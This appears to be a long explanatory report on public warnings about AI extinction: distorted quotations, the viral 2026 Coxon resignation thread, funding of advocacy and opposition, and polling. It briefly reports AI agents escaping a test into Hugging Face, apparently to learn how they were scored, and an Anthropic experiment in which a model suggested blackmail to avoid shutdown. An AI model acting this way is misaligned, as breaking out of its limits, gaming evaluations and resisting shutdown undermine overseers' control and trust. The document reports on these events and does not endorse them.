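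Comparing the numbers also makes large risks look small. A Windows Central headline said that Musk "conservatively" brought Yampolskiy's figure down to 20%, but a one-in-five chance of annihilation is cautious only compared with Yampolskiy's near certainty. Amodei understandably dislikes the term and refused to use it, but others applied it to the percentage he gave.

### What humour does to a warning

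Warnings seem to spread far when they are made as jokes. Weinberger's 2015 headline was about a financial bubble, and Altman's line about the end of the world was one item in a list of his opinions. People now remember that line. TechRadar made it a "quote of the day", and Tom's Guide and Linternaute each published an article about it. None of the three mentions the essay in which Altman made the case seriously. The joke is quick to read and requires no technical knowledge. In the same interview, Altman said that people are "more sensitive to theatrical extreme risk" than to slow, boring danger, to explain why they would rather live next to a coal plant than a nuclear one.

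Rogan later turned Musk's estimate into a joke. He told the comedian Andrew Schulz that Musk saw a 20% chance that "everything goes sideways", and compared it to Russian roulette with ten chambers and two bullets. Sportskeeda quotes him as saying that this made him nervous. The comparison matches Musk's figure, and a gun is much easier to picture than a percentage. But Rogan replaced "annihilation" with "sideways", and put the risk ahead of the optimism that Musk had put first. The Blaze's column also used the image of Russian roulette, with the executives loading the gun and asking the public to trust them.

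Humour also makes a warning easier to dismiss. People can tell anyone alarmed by Altman's remark that he was joking. Others hold the joke against him. Capital Brief commented that "if he was joking, it was ill-advised", and Linternaute describes readers who see him as a dangerous millionaire, willing to destroy the world if there is money to be made. Both responses address Altman's tone or character rather than whether AI could kill everyone. This is an inference from reactions to one famous joke, and an experiment might show that humour generally works differently.

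### How to check a frightening quotation

Most of the errors in these cases come from careless copying rather than outright forgery, and some attribute a statement to the wrong person. Shin, for example, names Musk among the signatories of the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Musk had signed the pause letter two months earlier, but he did not sign the statement.

Tom's Guide suggests asking when someone said the words, in what context, and what problem they were addressing. Those are good questions, but they don't cover numbers, and they can make a quotation look more harmless than it is. A fuller check has four steps:

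1. Find a recording or the earliest report. Note the date, who was speaking and what job they had.
2. Read the question and the sentences on either side of the quotation.
3. For a number, write down the event it covers, the time span and any assumptions. If the speaker didn't give one of these, leave it blank.
4. Look for what the speaker has written or said about the subject at greater length.

VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reports that Musk saw a chance of AI ending humanity, and that Hinton agreed and put the chance at 10% or 20%. It also reports that Hinton thought the benefits outweighed the risks, which would be surprising from one of the best-known people warning about AI.

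VCPost cites a Business Insider report on the Abundance Summit but reverses who was agreeing with whom. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* draws on the same report and quotes Musk as saying "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton". In Benzinga's longer quotation, Musk goes straight on to say that the positive scenario outweighs the negative one, so the hopeful line is his, and Hinton's only part in the exchange was the number Musk borrowed. That number is for the end of humanity, but no time span or assumptions are given, and The Hans India adds that Musk didn't explain how he had assessed the risk. His reply on X that month, in which he again called a great outcome more likely, is consistent with the hopeful line being his.

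## Why did one resignation post reach more than 100 million views?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher little known outside the industry, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Five days later X had displayed his post 169 million times, about 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024. The warning was not new, but Coxon posted it after a summer in which AI agents had broken into a real company, and people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him within hours. Both probably helped the post spread. Luck may have mattered just as much, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

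### Six days in September

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. ABC later mistakenly called him a safety researcher. He published his thread of seven posts just after 8 p.m. Eastern time on a Tuesday.

In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Most news reports quoted a sentence from the third post, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. In the fourth, he tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly.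 He was more hopeful in the sixth post, writing that US companies might agree to slow down together, though preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread began, giving his estimate of more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. VandeHei and Allen reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, noted that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Anthropic's own statement to CBS was about the strength of its safeguards.

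On Wednesday the story moved to newspapers and television. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. This was much milder than his first post. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had already pointed out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. That night Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models didn't scare him, but the idea of AI making itself more intelligent did. Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day and called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. In the United States, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) gave the subject seven minutes.

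More employees kept joining in. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected posts from nine current and former AI researchers and executives, including Coxon. Their views differed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability for "literal extinction", but that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote "I would burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

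By Thursday politicians in Washington and London were responding. On Friday the celebrity news site TMZ ran the story under the headline *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). On Saturday Dario Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it.

Amodei and Coxon were both on American television on Sunday morning. Amodei told CBS that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Coxon called the essay "great" and "a substantial step", as ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reported. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but argues that they agreed only about the danger, because Coxon had raised the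 idea of a temporary ban while Amodei wanted training to continue at a slower pace.

The post may have affected when the chief executives acted, but the evidence doesn't show that it forced them to. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for extreme caution two days before Coxon resigned, and the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind both predated the thread. Not everyone in the industry was persuaded, either. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that by 16 September some tech leaders were objecting to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

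### What 169 million views means

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". That is almost certainly wrong, because X counts how many times it displays a post. One person who scrolls past it on a phone and again on a laptop can add two views without reading it.

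Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* gives an estimate of 125 million daily users for X's mobile app in January 2026. If 100 million different people had seen the post overnight, that would be equivalent to four in five of those users. That's possible, but it's much more likely that repeat views make up a good part of the total.

The figure of 115 million views also counts only one of the seven posts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it next to the sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, but that sentence was in the third post. On 10 September, the third post had 24.1 million views, while the first, which does not mention extinction, had more than 150 million, according to Forlini (2026). X had therefore displayed the extinction claim in Coxon's own words about a sixth as often as the first post. Hubinger's reply, which contained the claim and a percentage,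 had 40.2 million views.

Views are an even weaker sign of agreement. The copy of the first post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows that it had 791,000 likes by 15 September. That is one like for every 214 views, and a like could mean that someone believed Coxon, admired him for resigning or wanted to find the post again later. The post also had 19,900 replies, some of them hostile.

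### Leike, Sharma and Coxon

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Leike's post got 6.1 million views and Sharma's roughly 1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

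Coxon's post got 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's and 169 times as many as Sharma's. Sharma's total is from the first 48 hours, but Coxon's post passed 150 million in less time than that, so the comparison is fair enough. The gap in reposts is much narrower. Sharma's post got about 5,000 in its first two days and Coxon's got 164,000 in five, 33 times as many. Sharma's post had one repost for every 200 views, and Coxon's had one for every 1,030. This is what one would expect if X had shown Coxon's post to many people with no special interest in AI, most of whom saw it and didn't repost it.

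| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million | 169 million |
| US opposition to data centres | barely an issue | becoming a majority | a clear majority |
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | no | no | yes |
| Senior colleagues still at the company agreed in public | no | no | yes |
| Posted on X | yes | yes | yes |

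The entries about colleagues rely on paddo, who describes silence from the companies after earlier resignations.

### An audience that was already alarmed

Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post spread so widely mainly because Americans had already turned against the AI industry, mostly over data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Three polling and research organisations dated the change to February and March 2026, when opposition rose from about a third of the public to a majority. A later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and that 77% worried about higher electricity bills.

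Sharma's post is evidence against this explanation. He resigned just as opinion was turning, yet his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's had in 2024, when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. Opposition hardened after February, so hostility could still have helped Coxon's thread. But people who are angry about their electricity bills aren't necessarily worried about human extinction, and polls about data centres can't show whether the people who shared the thread opposed data centres.

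The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the timing better. The OpenAI agents involved were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time, and both companies paused some of their tests.

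Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Coxon, who called the attack a warning shot, told ABC that the response was a sign of "the moment being ripe for this sort of chat".

Still, the break-in alone can't explain the post's reach. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out later that month, and some of its signatories, including Amodei, were far more senior than Coxon or Hubinger. It drew nothing like the September reaction, even though the audience was already alarmed and insiders were already speaking out.

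One difference is that Coxon's wording was blunter. Coxon named two companies and wrote that they were gambling with people's lives. Lambert says fear appeals to people because it is the simplest story. The July signatories wrote about "deliberately pacing" AI, not about extinction, and Leike's complaint about "shiny products" could be read as an ordinary disagreement about how to run a company. Paddo overlooks these differences in calling it the same warning each time.

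### Colleagues who agreed

According to paddo, the post spread because of the replies. An employer can dismiss one person's claim in a resignation as a grievance or a misunderstanding, but that becomes hard when the head of alignment science replies that the claim is correct and adds a number. paddo takes the term "preference cascade" from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves see others express it and decide it is now safe to do the same, which makes it safer for the next person.

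This matches the comparison with Leike and Sharma, and the timing is right, since Hubinger replied on the first evening. The view counts fit less well. Hubinger was quoting Coxon's third post, so anyone who clicked through from his reply would have landed there, and the third post had fewer views than the reply. Most of the first post's views must have come some other way, such as through reposts or X's recommendations. Hubinger's reply could still have helped indirectly by giving journalists a stronger story and other people something to debate. His reply could also have reached 40 million views because Coxon's thread was already spreading.

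Amodei's agreement came too late to explain much of the post's reach, because his essay appeared on Saturday. The post had already passed 150 million views on Thursday afternoon, about 89% of its Sunday total.

Coxon had claimed that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger, Marks and other colleagues confirmed this in their replies. Because they know first-hand what they and the people around them believe, their replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim, but much weaker evidence that AI will in fact kill everyone.

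### What Coxon gave up, and where he posted

Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. A warning is easier to believe when it costs the speaker something, and Axios noted that earlier researchers had resigned after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. (He still had a stake in OpenAI.)

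This may have made people trust him, but it can't explain how the post first spread so widely. When Axios published the story as a scoop, the post already had 115 million views, about two-thirds of its eventual total. Before then, most people knew only that he had resigned, as Leike and Sharma also had.

Axios describes X as AI researchers' group chat, where people in the industry announce models, argue over papers and discuss who is leaving which company, often before anyone else reports it. Researchers used the site this way long before Musk bought it, and more executives have joined recently, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang in July 2026. If the thread had been on another platform, Hubinger might not have seen it within 83 minutes, and reporters might not have seen his reply.

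But Leike and Sharma also posted on X, so the platform can't explain the difference in reach between their posts and Coxon's. People who follow AI closely are a tiny part of X's users, so the group chat can explain how the argument started so quickly but not how it reached everyone else.

### How a cascade works

Once a claim starts to spread, people can come to believe it because it is spreading. Lichtenberg discusses two versions of this idea. In the first, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and each repetition makes it seem more plausible. A person who heard about Coxon on CNN, PBS and TMZ in the same week might have felt that the evidence was growing, although all three were covering the same thread.

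The second version, an information cascade, can happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and anyone who examines the evidence alone judges it correctly two times out of three. People give their verdicts in turn. Each person hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and goes with their own evidence in a tie.

1. Ann looks at her evidence, concludes that the claim is true and says so.
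2. Ben looks at his, reaches the same conclusion and agrees with her.
3. Cara's evidence suggests that the claim is false. But Ann's and Ben's verdicts each double the odds that it is true, while her own evidence only halves them. That leaves odds of 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour, so she sensibly agrees with the others.
4. Dev knows that Cara would have agreed whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and he agrees too, as does everyone after him.

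A hundred people may endorse the claim, but their endorsements rest on the evidence of two. The chance that Ann and Ben both endorse the claim and everyone follows them is 1 in 9 if it is false and 4 in 9 if it is true. A cascade can therefore spread a true claim as well as a false one, and in this example a true claim is more likely to spread. Showing that Coxon's warning spread through a cascade does not show that the warning is mistaken.

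People on X don't take turns, and Coxon's colleagues weren't just copying him, because they had their own work to go on. But their judgements weren't independent. Coxon told ABC that conversations about the big risks came up a couple of times a week wherever you worked in the company. Lambert, who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, believes that living among people who share their views distorts the researchers' forecasts. If so, nine alarmed researchers should count for more than one, but for much less than nine strangers who each reached the same conclusion alone.

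The opinions people could see were also lopsided. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job". (By Coxon's own account it was four months.) Bremmer's reply had 20,300 views in the copy Osterhout reproduced, while Hubinger's post had 40.2 million on 10 September. Users who judged the balance of opinion by what they saw on screen would have seen Hubinger's agreement about 2,000 times as often as Bremmer's doubt.

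None of this proves that an information cascade took place, because the theory is about what people conclude, and a view count only measures how often X displayed the post. A cascade of attention is more plausible. People look at what others are looking at, and platforms tend to recommend posts that have already had a strong response, so a small early advantage can become very large.

### Luck, and what one case can't separate

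Small early advantages are often accidental. Lichtenberg suggests that a post may cross a threshold of visibility that an almost identical one does not, because of when the algorithm picked it up or which accounts shared it first. Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, on 8 September, the same day that *The Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story Coxon had arranged beforehand. Some people took the arranged story as a sign of an organised campaign, but Lambert thinks nobody involved knew the post would spread so far, and Coxon told ABC "I wasn't actually hoping for any big response".

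The comparison with earlier resignations weakens some explanations. X was the platform each time, and the story about Coxon's shares came out after the post had received most of its views. Hostility to data centres may have helped the post spread, but it did not visibly help Sharma.

The effects of the break-in at Hugging Face, the support from serving colleagues and the bluntness of the message are harder to separate, because the resignations differ in all three. They may not be separate causes. When Marks backed Coxon up, he mentioned models that had hacked their way out of tests, so the summer's incidents may be part of the reason he and others were ready to speak. Luck can't be ruled out either, even if all three mattered.

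X could help explain the thread's reach by publishing when the views arrived and which posts people came from. That data would show whether the thread was already spreading before Hubinger replied. Comparing the thread with another resignation post would also help, particularly one in equally plain language that no colleague publicly supports.

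## Who promotes the warnings, and who campaigns against them?

Non-profits that fear AI could cause human extinction pay popular YouTube and TikTok creators to talk about the danger, and train others to do so. AI companies and their investors fund political campaigns and advertising that promote AI and oppose strict regulation. Both efforts began before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and some critics argue that his online post was part of an organised campaign.

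### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026.

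ControlAI paid to reach people who already watched those channels. Many of them might have watched whatever the topic, so the figures are weak evidence of interest in extinction. A YouTube view usually means more than a view on X, since the video has to play, but it doesn't show that the viewer watched to the end or agreed.

This is a new strategy for the AI safety movement. For about a decade, its wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, came to think that there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control, but too few people explaining it to the public. *How to Engage with New Media* (DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell, 2026) gives similar advice to non-profits in other fields, urging those that want to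 influence policy to master the new media where Americans now get their news.

Some groups fund creators for more than a single video. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme in 2025 and has paid for 30 projects. Its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that period was about AI's impact on society. That topic can include extinction, but also subjects such as jobs. Jobs are the main AI subject of one fellow, Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT.

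Creators who take the money don't always share the fear. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions. His unsponsored interviews have featured critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

### Who pays, and what viewers find out

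The movement's most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and gives through Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both invested early in Anthropic, so opponents suspect that the warnings serve that company. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not connect either man to ControlAI's sponsorships. The Future of Life Institute owes much of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

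YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, and then labels the video. American advertising rules also require people to disclose when a company has paid them to recommend a product, but it is less clear how those rules apply when a charity pays for a video about an idea. Fellowships and grants are even harder for viewers to notice. If a TikTok creator suddenly spends two months on AI, followers won't know about a 60% rule unless the creator mentions it.

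### What creators make from the companies' own material

AI companies supply much of the material for these videos, some of it directly. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave interviews for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the threat from AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April. At a Frame Fellowship event, Ladish and other speakers advised creators to look for ideas in research papers, including those from companies they want governments to regulate.

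Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called *Species*, described how he had done this. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. He then found a detail deep in the paper, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. (YouTube may have begun recommending it for other reasons too.)

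Anthropic's paper describes a test in which models could leave an executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert, but the test was a simulation and the executive was fictional. Someone who saw only the title would not know this. The clipped quotations of Altman and Musk also come from real sources and leave out the part that makes them less frightening.

Ladish, who simplifies in a different way, practised his warning on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He found that technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, while "I think we might all die" made them ask for more. But this approach gives people the conclusion before any of the reasons for it.

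### The campaign against the warnings

The best-funded opponents work through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That November, its non-profit arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign to promote a single set of national AI rules in place of separate state laws. Meta has funded its own super PACs.

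According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the industry's super PACs call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, has started another super PAC. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need more than 80 years to spend $100 million on videos. But the safety side has other money too. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The contest is therefore partly between rival companies, not just between the industry and its critics.

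OpenAI has ties to both sides. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and agreed in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, while Brockman has given money to a super PAC that opposes many of the proposed rules. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers" for a petrol bomb attack on Altman's home. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a particular law about it without contradicting themselves, but the public hears quite different messages from the same company.

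Much of AI companies' own advertising competes with the warnings for attention without mentioning them. OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial, in February 2025, showed a series of human achievements that included fire, the wheel and the Moon landing and ended with ChatGPT.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, attack the creators' videos. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* collects their reactions to PLZDONTKILLUS, a month-long, all-expenses-paid residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called the inner circle of AI doomerism a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" and wrote that young people ruin their lives by believing its propaganda. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, wrote that "psyop factories" would cause mass anxiety more dangerous than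 AI products.

"Dark money" usually means political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. It is fair to ask who pays for a free month of video-making, but Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors either. Researchers could test Verdon's claim about anxiety, though he gives no evidence for it in his post. Clarke would side with the accelerationists "every time", but thinks their enthusiasm for progress whatever the consequences strikes other people as unhinged.

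Both campaigns also have critics who object to how the debate is being conducted. Merve Hickok, who leads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, worries that many safety advocates are too close to the AI companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

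### Was Coxon's post orchestrated?

A week after Coxon resigned, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, argued that the press was wrong to portray him as a programmer who had become alarmed by his work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who took jobs at the companies and then chose his moment to speak, with the support of the effective altruism movement.

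Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many consider AI one of the most important dangers to reduce. The movement faces accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Goertzel bases the argument on Coxon's past. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits. Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000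 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has for years advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

If these details are right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he began building it, which makes a sudden conversion less likely. But a scholarship from 2022 isn't evidence of who knew about his resignation in 2026, and careers advice might explain why he took the job but not how he left it. Goertzel's claim that Coxon timed his exit for maximum effect is an inference, which he presents as only probable. Goertzel also accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

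Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, made a more specific accusation on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted its summary on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Pirate Wires reported that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but that unnamed sources said DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

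The claim about Soares matters more than the one about Coxon's interviews. Someone whose post has just reached tens of millions of views might well want help with his calls, but booking Soares beforehand would mean the firm knew the post was coming. However, the Soares claim rests on one anonymous source, and no established news organisation appears to have confirmed it.

Coxon doesn't appear to have answered the report in public. Two weeks earlier, he said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt" (Fortune, 2026), but he was responding to a different charge, that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful.

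Coxon did prepare some publicity, arranging an exclusive with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. In the Journal's report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he described colleagues who used words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame". He also told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A critic could see that praise as useful to Anthropic, though Coxon had just accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

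The timing limits how much a publicist could have achieved. Even if DEY. booked every television interview, the post had most of its views before Coxon appeared on CNN. The Journal's story could have helped earlier, but much of the sharing was probably informal. Forlini reported that the message had turned up in a group chat, a first for the writer.

The *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, made the broadest accusation in October. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, did give the statement organisational support. Wang links both to effective altruism through their funders and their leaders' past jobs and political donations.

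Some of these links are real but do little to prove a plan. Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, but that fund collapsed in November 2022, before Hedley became a director. People who know each other and share funders can organise quickly after an event without having planned it. Messages or contracts from before 8 September would be much stronger evidence than a list of former employers.

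### What promotion can change

A publicist can get someone onto television, and a sponsor can put a claim in front of a million people, but neither affects whether the speaker believes the claim or whether AI could kill everyone. People can hire a publicist or post alone whether or not they are sincere. Advertisers have promoted both true and false claims about tobacco, and medical studies established which were true.

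Promotion does affect whom the public hears from. Campaign groups look for alarmed insiders and super PACs for confident ones, so the number of people making a claim online is a poor guide to how many experts agree with it. People would also have some reason to doubt what Coxon says about himself if he denied having outside help while a firm was booking his interviews. They would still have to judge separately whether Evan Hubinger was right that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

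## How many people think AI could destroy humanity?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to destroy humanity, or worried that it could, ranged from 27% to 73%. Most of the spread seems to come from how pollsters asked the question. Between a quarter and a half thought it was likely, including up to a fifth who thought it was very likely or almost certain. Nearly three-quarters were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hardly anyone named AI as one of the issues that mattered most to them.

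### The main polls

The lowest figure comes from the online magazine The Argument, where Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest, with 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The results from Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and a Politico poll by the London firm Public First fall in between. Anadolu Agency reported the Politico results in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

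| Poll | Date | Sample | Outcome in the question | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very likely (20%), somewhat likely (34%) | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI destroys humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant risk (20%), moderate risk (26%) | 63% |
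| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% |

(The Yahoo/YouGov answers add up to 53% and not 54% because of rounding.)

Three other polls from that autumn measured a more general unease. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research centre, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough,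 according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). People could give any of these answers because they fear for their jobs or privacy, so the results are weak evidence of how many believe AI could cause human extinction.

### "Likely", "moderate risk" and "concerned"

A person could give three polls different answers without changing her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone. She would tell Yahoo/YouGov that this was "not very likely". She might well tell Politico that the risk was moderate or even significant, because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is far worse than the risks people usually accept. And she could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned.

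Musk, who puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, would probably also choose "not very likely". Despite his warnings, that answer would place him among the 47% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought the end of humanity unlikely. That group therefore includes people who take the danger seriously. The 17% who told Politico that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity went much further than Musk or Amodei ever has.

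Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest of the four to agree with. "Could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people take it as a question about how likely the disaster is and others as a question about how bad it would be.

YouGov (2023) asked a stricter question in November 2023, about how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's poll came nearly three eventful years later, so wording can't be the only reason for the 30-point gap. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives 2026 figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both are well below Quinnipiac's 73% for everyone, which suggests that the softer wording added a good deal.

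Adding a condition to the question also changes its meaning. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on this issue, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to have proper safeguards could agree with that.

Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate", and without them the total is 37%. People with no firm opinion often pick an answer near the middle of a scale, and some of that 26% may have done so. The Express Tribune listed all three answers but rounded their total up to "about two-thirds", and Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), presented a judgement about risk as a fear. The Argument's own headline weakened "likely" to "could".

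### The same word, half the result

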